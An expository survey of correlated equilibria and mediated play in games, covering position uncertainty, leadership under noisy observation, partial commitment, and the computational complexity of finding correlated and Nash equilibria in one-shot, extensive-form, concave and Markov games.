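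Players may also see earlier cooperation, as in Gallice and Monzón (2018), *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*, where they do not know their position but observe the actions of some of the players before them. They contribute to a public good to induce later players to do the same. This fails with two players, because a player who saw the other cooperate would know that they were second and would not contribute. With three it can work. Suppose that a contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives each of the three players 0.7, and that each player sees only what the previous one did. If all three contribute, each gets 1.1. A player who sees a contribution is equally likely to be second or third. Not contributing gives them 0.7 if they are second, since the third then stops too, and 1.4 if they are third. The average is 1.05, so contributing is better. The first player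 knows that they are first, and would get nothing by not contributing, because the others would not contribute either.

Cooperation is harder to sustain here when players can see contributions. Each contribution has to give every player at least 2/3, but 1/2 would be enough if players could see only failures to contribute. The first player would then not know that they were first, so a player considering stopping would have to allow for the possibility that both of the others would stop too.

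### Outcomes for every possible order

Salcedo defines an interdependent-choice equilibrium as an outcome that a mediator can achieve by choosing the order of moves, seeing what players do and advising each of them privately. Take two players, and let f(a, s) be the probability that the mediator draws the profile (a, s) and has player i move first. Let wᵢ(b) be the lowest payoff that the other player can hold player i to when player i plays b. The distribution p is an interdependent-choice equilibrium if there is an order of moves such that, for every player i and every pair of actions a and b,

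Σ [p(a, s) × uᵢ(a, s) − f(a, s) × wᵢ(b) − (p(a, s) − f(a, s)) × uᵢ(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other player's actions s. If player i never moves first, f is zero and the inequality is the ordinary obedience constraint. If player i always moves first, the mediator can punish every deviation. The two players cannot both move first, so the mediator can never threaten both of them with certain punishment. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain than in a game that patient players repeat indefinitely, where each of them always has a future to lose.

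Salcedo proves that these distributions are exactly the Nash equilibrium outcomes of all game trees in which the players make the same choices without repetition, side payments or binding agreements. As with Aumann's signals, the proof replaces whatever the players learn in such a tree with only a recommendation, because players who know less have fewer ways to deviate profitably.

In Chicken, this allows both drivers to swerve every time, for a total payoff of 12 compared with 10.5 in the best correlated equilibrium. A driver who goes instead gets 7 if the other has already swerved. If the other has not yet moved, the mediator tells the other driver to go, and both get 0. Going therefore yields 3.5 on average, less than the 6 from swerving.

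The threat looks less credible here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a driver who knew that the other had gone would rather swerve. The mediator can solve this by sometimes telling just one driver to go when nobody has disobeyed. Suppose the mediator draws "both swerve" with probability 0.98 and "only this driver goes" with probability 0.01 for each driver. A driver told to go then assumes that the mediator drew this outcome, expects the other to swerve, and obeys. The total payoff falls only to 11.94. According to Salcedo, the mediator can make the threats credible in every game without strictly dominated actions, either exactly or after an arbitrarily small change to the distribution.

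Doval and Ely ask the same question about games in which the players may also have private information about the state. *Sequential Information Design* characterises every outcome that can arise in an equilibrium under some order of moves and some information structure. Bergemann and Morris characterised the outcomes that can arise under different information structures when the players move simultaneously. An analyst who knows the payoffs, but not the order of moves or what each player had seen, can use Doval and Ely's result to identify behaviour that could not arise in any equilibrium.

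The result covers trees that meet three conditions, and Doval and Ely give an example to show why each is needed. First, players must choose their own actions. If player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma could hand in a form that made her copy player 2, then player 2 would cooperate, because he would get 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Mutual cooperation would then require only that both players prefer it to mutual defection, however much a lone defector would gain.

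Players must also know which action they are choosing. In an example with three players, player 1 gets at least 1 from action A and at most 0.5 from action B, so he would never obey a recommendation to play B. But suppose he can play a sealed envelope that contains A or B with equal probability. The other two players do not know which it is, and their responses give him 5.5 on average if it is A and 0.25 if it is B. If he openly plays A, their responses give him only 1. He therefore chooses the envelope, which gives him 2.875 on average, and half the time he plays B, which he would never knowingly choose.

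The last condition is that players cannot give up some of their actions before choosing among the rest. In an example that Doval and Ely adapt from Myerson, player 1 chooses between T, M and B, and player 2 chooses between L and R. If player 1 chooses T, both players get 2 whatever player 2 does. If they choose M and L, she gets 5 and he gets 1. If they choose B and R, she gets 1 and he gets 5. Otherwise, both get 0.

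Suppose player 1 can give up T, after which a public coin toss selects either (M, L) or (B, R). Her expected payoff from giving up T is 3, so she does. If she still had T when the coin selected (B, R), she would play T and get 2 instead of 1.

### Leaders seen through noise

Hiding information about earlier moves helps the players in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can hurt a leader, who relies on the follower knowing what she has done. In the first leadership game, with player 1 as the leader, the payoffs were:

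| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If player 2 sees player 1's action before he moves, she plays D and gets 2, compared with 1 in the simultaneous game.

Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even slight noise can eliminate this advantage if the players use pure strategies. Suppose player 2 sees the wrong action one time in a hundred. If he is sure that player 1 plays D, he takes seeing U to be an error and still plays R. Player 1 can therefore switch to U and get 3, so D cannot be part of a pure equilibrium. In the only pure equilibrium, player 1 plays U and player 2 plays L whatever he sees. Each gets 1, the same as if player 2 had seen nothing.

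Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. In one mixed equilibrium of this example, player 1 plays D with probability 0.99. Player 2 always plays R if he sees D, and plays R about 49% of the time if he sees U. When he sees U, she is equally likely to have played U or D, so he is indifferent between L and R. The risk that he will answer with L makes her indifferent between U and D, and she gets about 1.99. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that there is always an equilibrium close to the leadership outcome when the noise is small.

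The example also has a third equilibrium, in which player 1 plays D only 1% of the time and gets about 1.01. So whether player 1 still benefits from leading despite the noise depends on which equilibrium the players expect. Van Damme and Hurkens argued for the equilibrium close to the leadership outcome, using a theory of equilibrium selection that draws on work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

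The follower may also have to pay to find out what the leader has done. In 2004 Eilon Solan and Leeat Yariv studied games with espionage, in which one player can buy noisy information about the other's decision. Suppose, more simply, that player 2 can pay 0.1 to see player 1's action without error. If he were sure that she played D, he would save the money and play R, and she would switch to U. But in one equilibrium she plays D with probability 0.9, while he pays to look half the time and otherwise plays R. Looking gives him 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the same as playing R without looking. She gets 2 from D, and from U she gets 1 if he looks and 3 if he does not, which also averages 2.

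Being spied on doubles player 1's payoff compared with the simultaneous game, while player 2's falls from 1 to 0.9. The resulting distribution is not a correlated equilibrium, because she mostly plays a strictly dominated action. But it satisfies player 2's obedience constraints, so she could also have achieved it by committing to a correlated strategy. It is still an equilibrium for her to play U and for him to play L without looking.

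### Leaders who can only narrow their options

A leader may rule out some of her actions without committing to a single one. A firm that builds a large factory, for example, has ruled out some levels of output but not chosen its exact output. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, model this as a collection of sets that together contain all the leader's actions. She publicly selects one of the sets, and then both players act simultaneously, with the leader restricted to that set. The game reduces to ordinary leadership if each set contains a single action, and to the simultaneous game if the only set contains every action.

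In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce, and a firm that produces x when its rival produces y earns x − xy − 0.6x². If they choose simultaneously, each produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. A leader that can commit fully produces 1, which drives its rival's output to zero, and earns 0.4.

Suppose the leader can commit only to producing less than 3/2 or to producing at least 3/2. If she picks the lower range, the outcome is the same as in the simultaneous game. If she picks the higher one, she produces exactly 3/2, her rival produces nothing, and she earns 0.15. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that whenever the leader chooses among intervals that do not overlap, as here, she gets at least her lowest payoff in the simultaneous game.

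With other sets, she can do worse than if she couldn't commit. Suppose one set runs from just above 1/8 to 1/3, and the other contains everything else. If she chooses the first, she produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081. If she chooses the second, her rival may expect her to produce 1/8 and therefore produce about 0.73. Her best response would be about 0.23, but her set has a gap between 1/8 and 1/3. Since 1/8 is slightly closer, she produces that and earns only about 0.024. Foreseeing this, she picks the first set and earns about a third less than in the simultaneous game. Across all possible collections of sets, the least she can earn in equilibrium is about 0.064.

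Her loss depends on what her rival expects. The second set also contains 5/11, and if both firms expected the simultaneous outcome after she chose 5/11, she would choose it and earn 0.124. In general, if the players always reach the equilibrium she likes best after she moves, she gets at least her best simultaneous payoff. She can also guarantee her lowest simultaneous payoff if she can choose not to commit.

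Bizzotto and colleagues give a sufficient condition for such losses in games with a single simultaneous equilibrium, where each player's action always affects the other in the same direction. A loss is possible if the product of the slopes of the two players' best replies at that equilibrium is above 1/2. In the example, each firm cuts its output by 5/6 of a unit for every unit its rival adds, so the product is 25/36, or about 0.69.

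The same analysis applies when the leader can choose any action but the follower observes it imperfectly. Suppose a mediator tells the follower only which set contains the leader's action. If the follower always assumes that she has chosen the best action for herself in that set, given his reply, the possible outcomes are exactly those of partial commitment. A regulator can therefore influence both firms' production by deciding how much one firm learns about the other's output. Bizzotto and colleagues find that revealing only which of two sets contains the leader's output can serve goals such as total welfare or consumer surplus better than full disclosure or no disclosure.

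## Computing correlated equilibria of one-shot games

Before a mediator can recommend anything, somebody has to find a distribution that the players will obey. In a one-shot game this is a linear program. Its variables are the probabilities p(s) of the action profiles s, and it maximises

Σ p(s) × w(s)

subject to every player's obedience constraints, with probabilities that are never negative and add up to 1. The weight w(s) measures how much the mediator values the profile s. It could be the players' total payoff, or zero everywhere if any correlated equilibrium will do.

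With n players and m actions each, the program has mⁿ variables and nm(m − 1) obedience constraints. Chicken has four of each, and a game with two players and 50 actions each has 2,500 variables and 4,900 constraints. The program's size grows polynomially with the size of the payoff table, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

In November 2026 OpenAI settled what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes as the two big open problems in optimization. It found an algorithm that solves linear programs using a number of arithmetic operations that depends only on the number of variables and constraints, not on the number of digits in the payoffs. It also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Many solvers use the simplex method, which walks along the edges of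 a polytope from corner to corner. The disproof means that some polytopes have corners too far apart for any such walk between them to be short.

### Why Nash equilibria are harder to find

In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so p(s) has to be a product of the players' own probabilities. This condition is not linear, since both pure equilibria of Chicken satisfy it but their average, the public coin, does not. In a two-player game, finding an equilibrium would be a linear problem if we knew which actions each player uses with positive probability, but a player with 50 actions has more than 10¹⁵ possible sets of them.

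NP-hardness is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium, because it usually concerns whether a solution exists, and every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Computer scientists instead use the class PPAD, which they define by a search problem called End-of-Line. The problem involves a large number of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist because the given path has to stop somewhere.

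The problem is difficult because the input does not list the points. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines the input as two circuits, which compute the next and the previous point from a point's name. If the names are 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the path could take almost that many steps. PPAD contains every search problem that a computer can translate into this problem in polynomial time.

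Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that the problem is in the class PPAD and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) restates the known result that the problem remains PPAD-complete even if each player's payoff may fall short of the payoff of a best reply by an amount that shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

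Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, but *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) reports that researchers believe they are. Some of the evidence comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Bitansky and colleagues that links the hardness of PPAD to two problems cryptographers assume are hard.

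Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, argue that an equilibrium concept is implausible as a model of behaviour if its equilibria are intractable to compute. They quote Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." The argument is weaker for any particular market, since PPAD-completeness is a worst-case result and the game that describes that market may be easy to solve.

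### Many players

The linear program also becomes unmanageable when there are many players. If each has two actions, its size grows as follows:

| Players | Variables | Obedience constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 60 | more than 10¹⁸ | 120 |

The payoff table is just as unwieldy, but most large games of interest have a much shorter description. Suppose 20 players with two actions each sit in a ring, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their two neighbours. Eight numbers per player, 160 in all, describe the game. This is an example of a graphical game, in which a network shows who affects whom. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game against every other player, uses the same action in all of them and adds up the payoffs. In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and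 the delay on each depends on how many players use it.

For some games with short descriptions, writing down a correlated equilibrium could take a million probabilities. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a way to compute one in time polynomial in the length of the game's description.

### The ellipsoid against hope

Their algorithm builds on Hart and Schmeidler's game between a mediator and a critic, in which the critic's strategy puts a weight on each obedience constraint. The critic's linear program looks for weights that win at least 1 against every action profile. In the ring game, it has 40 variables, one per weight, and 1,048,576 constraints, one per action profile. It has no solution, because the mediator can answer any weights with independent strategies for the players that hold the critic's expected winnings to exactly zero.

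The ellipsoid method suits a program of this shape. It starts with a ball large enough to contain a solution if there is one, and tests the centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the half of the ball on the wrong side, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and tests the new centre. It needs only one violated constraint for each centre, so it doesn't need a full list of constraints. When the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, the method stops and reports that there is none.

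Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run the method on the critic's program although they know that it will fail, which is why they call it "ellipsoid against hope". At each centre they solve linear equations to find the mediator's independent reply. This reply earns zero where the program requires a loss of at least 1, so it gives a violated constraint. The method stops after polynomially many steps, and some mixture of the replies found by then earns at least zero against every critic. That mixture is a correlated equilibrium. A second linear program, with one variable per reply and the 40 obedience constraints, finds the proportions of the mixture.

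In Chicken, for instance, suppose the method has collected two replies. In one, player 1 swerves with probability 0.9 and player 2 with probability 0.3, and in the other the roles are reversed. Neither is an equilibrium, because player 1 would do better by always swerving in the first, and player 2 in the second. If the mediator tosses a coin to choose between them, both drivers swerve with probability 0.27, each driver is the only one to go with probability 0.33, and they crash with probability 0.07. A driver who hears "swerve" expects a payoff of 3.8 from obeying and 3.15 from going. A driver who hears "go" expects about 5.78 from obeying and 5.3 from swerving. The mixture is therefore a correlated equilibrium.

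The coefficients of the second program are differences between expected payoffs when all players randomise independently. The textbook formula for these expectations sums over every action profile, so the algorithm needs a shortcut for each class of games. In the ring, it averages over only the four combinations of the neighbours' actions. In a congestion game, it adds the other drivers one at a time and updates the probability that a given number of them use each road. Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), state the general result that a fast algorithm for expected payoffs is enough to compute a correlated equilibrium quickly. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) gives the shortcut for a variant of polymatrix games in which players receive the largest of their payoffs instead of the sum.

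### An exact version

*Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2010) identifies a flaw in the algorithm's stopping rule. Each constraint the algorithm uses is an average of the critic's original constraints and can take more digits to write down than any of them. The stopping rule is based on the length of the original constraints, so the collected replies may not quite suffice for an exact equilibrium. In one symmetric game with three players and two actions each, the algorithm cannot produce an exact equilibrium, because the only one of the form it looks for has irrational probabilities. The paper's corrected version comes as close to an equilibrium as the user likes, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of correct digits.

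Jiang and Leyton-Brown made the method exact again by replacing each independent reply with a single action profile. The reply earns zero on average, so at least one of the profiles it might produce earns zero or more. They find one by fixing the players' actions in turn. For player 1, they compute the mediator's expected earnings from each action while everyone else still randomises, and keep an action for which this is at least zero. They then do the same for player 2, and so on. In the ring this takes at most 40 computations instead of a search through a million profiles. Every constraint the method uses is now one of the critic's original ones, so the usual stopping rule is correct.

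The result is also simpler, a list of profiles with rational probabilities. The list is no longer than Germano and Lugosi's bound, which is 41 profiles for 20 players with two actions each. But the speed guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. For a game of that size with whole-number payoffs up to 10, the proof bounds the number of ellipsoid steps at about 21 trillion. Jiang and Leyton-Brown say that they could tighten this bound and wanted only to show that it is polynomial.

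Both algorithms also need a list of each player's actions, which may be too long to write out if, for example, players choose routes through a road network. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a class of games where each player chooses a point in a polytope, computing an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in those games.

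### The best equilibrium

The ellipsoid against hope finds some correlated equilibrium, but its total payoff may be low. To find the one with the highest total payoff, Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, use the critic's weights to compute an adjusted total for each profile. This is the players' total payoff plus, for each obedience constraint that applies, the constraint's weight times what the player gains by obeying.

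In Chicken, we can bound the average total payoff of any correlated equilibrium by putting a weight of 3/4 on each driver's constraint against going when told to swerve, and zero on the other constraints. The adjusted total is the total payoff plus the drivers' weighted gains from obeying. If both swerve, each would gain 1 by going, so the adjusted total is 12 − 3/4 − 3/4 = 10.5. If only one goes, the other gains 2 by obeying, so it is 9 + 3/4 × 2 = 10.5. If they crash, it is 0. In a correlated equilibrium the average gain from obeying is never negative, so the average total payoff cannot exceed the average adjusted total, which is at most 10.5. Some correlated equilibrium always attains the bound given by the best weights, which in this game is 10.5.

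To test a set of prices, an algorithm must find the profile with the highest adjusted total. The mediator's independent reply doesn't help, because it only makes the gains from obeying cancel out and gives no information about the total. When all prices are zero, this means finding the profile with the highest total payoff, which is already NP-hard in many compactly described games.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard too, using a graphical game built from a logical formula. Each clause of the formula names three variables and, for each, the value that would satisfy the clause. Each variable has a player who chooses "true" or "false" and always gets 0. Each clause has a player who picks one of its three variables and gets 1 if that variable's player has chosen a value that satisfies the clause. If some assignment satisfies the formula,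 there is an equilibrium in which every clause player gets 1. Otherwise, no distribution gives them all 1 on average. Computing the best equilibrium would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Finding some equilibrium of this game is easy, since the variable players can choose anything and the clause players can reply.

| Game | Any correlated equilibrium | The best one |
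|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Anonymous games, including symmetric ones | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Graphical games on networks close to a tree | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Polymatrix games on trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Graphical and polymatrix games in general | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Congestion and scheduling games | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

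In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action, not on who they are. Twenty players with two actions can produce only 21 counts. An algorithm can find the best assignment of players to actions for each count, then compare the results. If the graph of which players affect each other's payoffs is a tree, an algorithm can instead work inward from the ends of the branches.

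Finding the best coarse correlated equilibrium can be easier than finding the best correlated equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown give a polynomial-time algorithm for the coarse problem in congestion games where each player picks a single resource, but they leave open how hard it is to find the best correlated equilibrium of those games.

### How long the plan has to be

For two players with N actions each, the bound on the support of an exact equilibrium is 2N(N − 1) + 1, which is uninformative because the game has only N² action profiles. An approximate equilibrium can have a much smaller support. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a distribution is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε on average by following a rule for replacing recommended actions.

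*Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium needs a number of profiles proportional to log²N/ε⁴, where N is the number of actions, and that this many always suffice. A coarse correlated equilibrium needs only about log N/ε². Squaring N doubles the number of profiles for a coarse correlated equilibrium and quadruples it for a correlated equilibrium. Halving ε multiplies the number by 4 for the coarse version and by 16 for the other.

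For the coarse version, the mediator can draw a sample from an exact equilibrium and use it as the list. The sample has to be accurate only for the 2N fixed actions to which a player might switch. With obedience constraints, each player has Nᴺ replacement rules, and the same argument gives a list longer than N. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz had already found a way to get a shorter list. Every two-player game has an approximate Nash equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log N)/ε² actions, and the list of all pairs of these actions has the square of that length.

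Soleymani and colleagues showed that correlation cannot shorten this list in general. They take a zero-sum game in which a coin toss decides who wins each cell of the table. Suppose there are 1,024 rows, and player 1 can infer from a recommendation that the opponent will choose one of ten particular columns. A given row wins against all ten with probability 1/1,024, so there is a 63% chance that at least one row does, in which case player 1 would switch to it. Each recommendation must therefore leave many of the opponent's actions possible, and this holds for both players at once. The lower bound applies only when ε exceeds a constant times √(log N)/N^(1/8). That expression is still about 0.66 for a million actions, so the theorem describes how the list grows but gives little information about games of ordinary size.

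A short list takes little memory. If two players have a million actions each, a profile takes 40 bits and the whole list takes on the order of log³N/ε⁴ bits, whereas a full table would need a trillion probabilities. Finding a short list may be harder than storing it. For games with n players and m actions each, *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013) proves that lists of length polynomial in log m and log n exist, but its polynomial-time algorithm guarantees only a length of about m log m + log n.

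Finding a correlated equilibrium can also take a lot of communication if each player knows only their own payoffs. Ganor and Karthik C. S. (2017), in *Communication Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Player Games*, construct a game in which two players must exchange at least on the order of N bits to find a correlated equilibrium with an error that shrinks polynomially in N. This does not conflict with the theorem on support, which allows a larger error. Less communication is needed when there are many players with few actions each. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, note that n such players can find an exact correlated equilibrium by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in n, although each player's payoff table grows exponentially. The players can run the ellipsoid against hope algorithm together, with each announcing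 only their own expected payoffs.

### Programs for a leader

When a leader and one follower have 50 actions each, the leader's single program has 2,500 variables and 2,450 obedience constraints. The older method solves 50 programs, one per follower action, each with 50 variables and 49 obedience constraints. The inequalities are the same, but in the single program they form 50 separate blocks linked only by the requirement that all the probabilities add up to 1.

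Conitzer and Korzhyk timed the two methods in 2011 on 50 games of this size from each of several families, using version 10 of the CPLEX solver. The single program was usually much faster, and was slower only on random zero-sum games. It may be faster because it gives the solver every block at once, so the solver can quickly drop follower actions that are clearly bad for the leader, while the older method solves each block to the end. In preliminary tests on larger games, the single program did relatively worse, which Conitzer and Korzhyk attributed to its heavier use of memory. The timings are 15 years old and depend on the solver, so they do not establish which method is faster today.

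## Computing correlated equilibria of games with several moves

The linear program for one-shot games also works for a game tree if each whole plan counts as an action, but it soon becomes too large to use. Suppose chance independently deals each of two players one of 20 cards, and each player looks at their own card and says yes or no. This tree has only 1,600 end points. But a plan must give an answer at each of a player's 20 information sets, one per card, so each player has 2²⁰ plans, more than a million. The linear program would need about 10¹² variables. The ellipsoid against hope doesn't avoid the problem, because it needs a list of each player's actions, which here are the plans.

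As with one-shot games, finding the best equilibrium can be much harder than finding any equilibrium. Complexity theorists usually turn the problem of finding the best one into the yes-or-no question of whether some equilibrium has a total payoff of at least a given amount. Unless noted otherwise, the table covers game trees with any number of players and with chance moves.

| | Any equilibrium | The best equilibrium |
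|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | PPAD-complete for two players | ∃ℝ-complete |
| **NFCE** | In PPAD | EXPTIME-complete |
| **EFCE** | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| **EFCCE** | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| **NFCCE** | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| **Agent-form correlated equilibrium** | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| **Communication equilibrium** | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
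| **Full-certification equilibrium** | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPTIME contains those that can be solved in exponential time. NP is contained in ∃ℝ, which is contained in PSPACE, which is contained in EXPTIME.

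### One EFCE

EFCE and NFCE differ in how many recommendations a player might hear. In the card game, a player in an EFCE hears "yes" or "no" for one card, so there are 40 possibilities. In an NFCE, the player hears one of a million plans, and each plan needs its own obedience constraints.

A player may be able to switch to any of a million plans, but this number is not the obstacle to computing an equilibrium, because an algorithm can find the best alternative plan by working back from the ends of the game tree. It picks the best action at the last information sets, then at the ones before them, and so on. A few inequalities per information set can therefore replace a separate constraint for each alternative plan.

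In 2008 Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel adapted the ellipsoid against hope to find an EFCE in polynomial time. Every EFCE is also an EFCCE, an NFCCE and an agent-form correlated equilibrium, so their algorithm finds those equilibria too. Polynomial-time algorithms now also exist for a stricter concept, the linear correlated equilibrium. Players see their whole plan and may change it by any rule that is linear in the plan's mathematical description. In the card game, for example, a player could do with the ace whatever the plan prescribes for the king.

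### One NFCE

Whether a computer can find an NFCE in polynomial time has been an open question since at least 2008. Algorithms from 2024 find an approximate NFCE in polynomial time for any fixed error, but their running time grows exponentially as the error shrinks.

Cheval, Horn and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding an exact NFCE is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to explore and derive the results. The result was already known for two-player trees, because every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE and finding a Nash equilibrium of such a tree is in PPAD. That argument fails with three or more players, because in some games every Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions.

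The algorithm starts with an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount ε by changing plans. This equilibrium gives each player a probability for every action at each of their information sets. Etessami had shown that finding one is in PPAD for trees with any number of players.

Next, the algorithm converts each player's probabilities into a mixture of a few whole plans. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each needs at most 21 plans, but ten such players would have 21¹⁰ combinations of plans, about 17 trillion. The algorithm therefore adds the players one at a time and uses a linear program to shorten the list of combinations after each addition. The linear program changes the probabilities but preserves what every player would gain from every deviation. The final list for the ten players has at most 4,201 combinations.

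The result is still only an approximate NFCE. The last step keeps the list of combinations but solves another linear program for new probabilities that satisfy every obedience constraint exactly. In Chicken, for example, if each driver independently swerves with probability 0.66 instead of 2/3, they are playing only an approximate equilibrium. But the list contains all four profiles, and some probabilities on those profiles form an exact equilibrium.

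Exact probabilities exist because the smallest violation achievable on a given list is either zero or at least some known number η. This violation is the optimal value of a linear program with rational coefficients, so it is a fraction, and the size of the game limits its denominator. If ε is less than η, the approximate equilibrium has a violation below η, so the smallest possible violation must be zero. For the ten players, the η in the proof has more than 15,000 zeros after the decimal point, even if every payoff is 0 or 1 and there are no chance moves. The theorem needs only that the number of digits grows polynomially, so it is not a practical method for games of this size.

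### Why a short list can be hard to find

Cheval and colleagues also prove that, for two players, finding an NFCE with a list of at most (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) combinations is PPAD-complete. Here dᵢ is the number of actions minus one, summed over player i's information sets. An NFCE with a list that short always exists.

The proof starts with a one-shot game in which a Nash equilibrium is hard to find. A public coin toss decides whether the players play that game or a matching game, in which each picks one of m labels. Player 1 wins if the labels agree and player 2 wins if they differ. Each player sees their plan for both games in advance, so in an NFCE the plan must not reveal anything about the opponent's label. That takes at least m² combinations of plans. If the original game has ten actions per player, the proof uses 8,192 labels, so the equilibrium must list at least 67.1 million combinations,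 and the limit on the list's length allows only 0.2% more. With so few extra combinations, the equilibrium can barely correlate the players' moves in the original game, so those moves are nearly independent and form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The limit on length makes these games hard. A mediator with a longer list could take a correlated equilibrium of the original game, which a linear program finds quickly, and combine each profile with every pair of labels. In the example, the list would be at most 100 times longer, which is still polynomial in the size of the game. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for NFCE. Whether the problem is PPAD-hard without a limit, or with a looser one, is still open.

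### Concave and polytope games

The evidence of hardness is stronger for a broader class of games. In a concave game, each player picks a point from a convex set, such as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and each player's payoff is a concave function of their own point. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard even with two players. Their result holds for every polynomial limit on the number of profiles, if the allowed error is small enough for that limit.

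The argument uses an imitation game built from a function f that maps the set of points to itself. Player 1 chooses x and loses the squared distance from x to player 2's point y, while player 2 loses the squared distance from y to f(x). In a Nash equilibrium where neither player randomises, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f, and finding fixed points is PPAD-hard.

A mediator's advice can leave the players uncertain about each other. A player who wants to minimise the average squared distance to an uncertain target should choose the target's average. Every x that the mediator recommends is therefore an average of possible y's, and every y is an average of possible values of f(x). So the points recommended to player 1 form a fixed set, meaning that each is a weighted average of the values of f at points in the set. An algorithm that finds correlated equilibria therefore also finds fixed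 sets.

Fixed sets can be easier to find than fixed points, but the points in a fixed set need not be fixed points. The function f(x) = 1 − x on the numbers from 0 to 1 has the fixed point 1/2, but {0, 1} is also a fixed set because f swaps 0 and 1. The proof avoids this problem by using a new function that moves each point only a small part of the way to f(x). If it moves each point a tenth of the way, the new function is 0.1 + 0.8x, and its only fixed set is {1/2}.

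More generally, suppose the slowed function takes some points round in a cycle. The steps are short, so if the cycle has few points, they all lie close together and f pushes them in nearly the same direction. But the steps must add up to zero because the cycle returns to its start. Each step must therefore be tiny relative to its speed, which makes every point nearly a fixed point of f. For a fixed set that uses averages, the proof also runs copies of f at several speeds side by side and requires the same weights to work for all of them, so at least one copy must contain a nearly fixed point.

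Here too, the problem is easy if the list is long enough. If we start at any point and apply f 1,000 times, every point in the resulting list except the first is exactly the value of f at another point in the list. The list is therefore a fixed set with an error of about 1/1,000.

The hardness extends to polytope games, where linear inequalities describe the points that each player can choose and payoffs are linear in each player's own point. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this for exponentially small errors. For errors that shrink only polynomially, it follows from the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which is roughly that approximately satisfying most of the conditions in a PPAD problem is as hard as solving it. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture. A game tree can be written as a polytope game, but the polytopes in the hardness proof do not come from trees, so the result does not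 settle the complexity of NFCE.

### Markov games

Correlated equilibria are easier to compute in games where the players see everything that has happened. In a Markov game, all players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and the actions determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gave the first algorithm for normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) in these games whose running time is polynomial in both the size of the game and the inverse of the error. The algorithm requires a fixed number of players and a fixed last round.

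The natural method would be to solve the last round first, replace each of its states by the expected payoffs, and work backwards. This works for advice on arrival but fails for NFCE. In their example, player 1 can stop and get 1.25 or continue to a game where both players want to match:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

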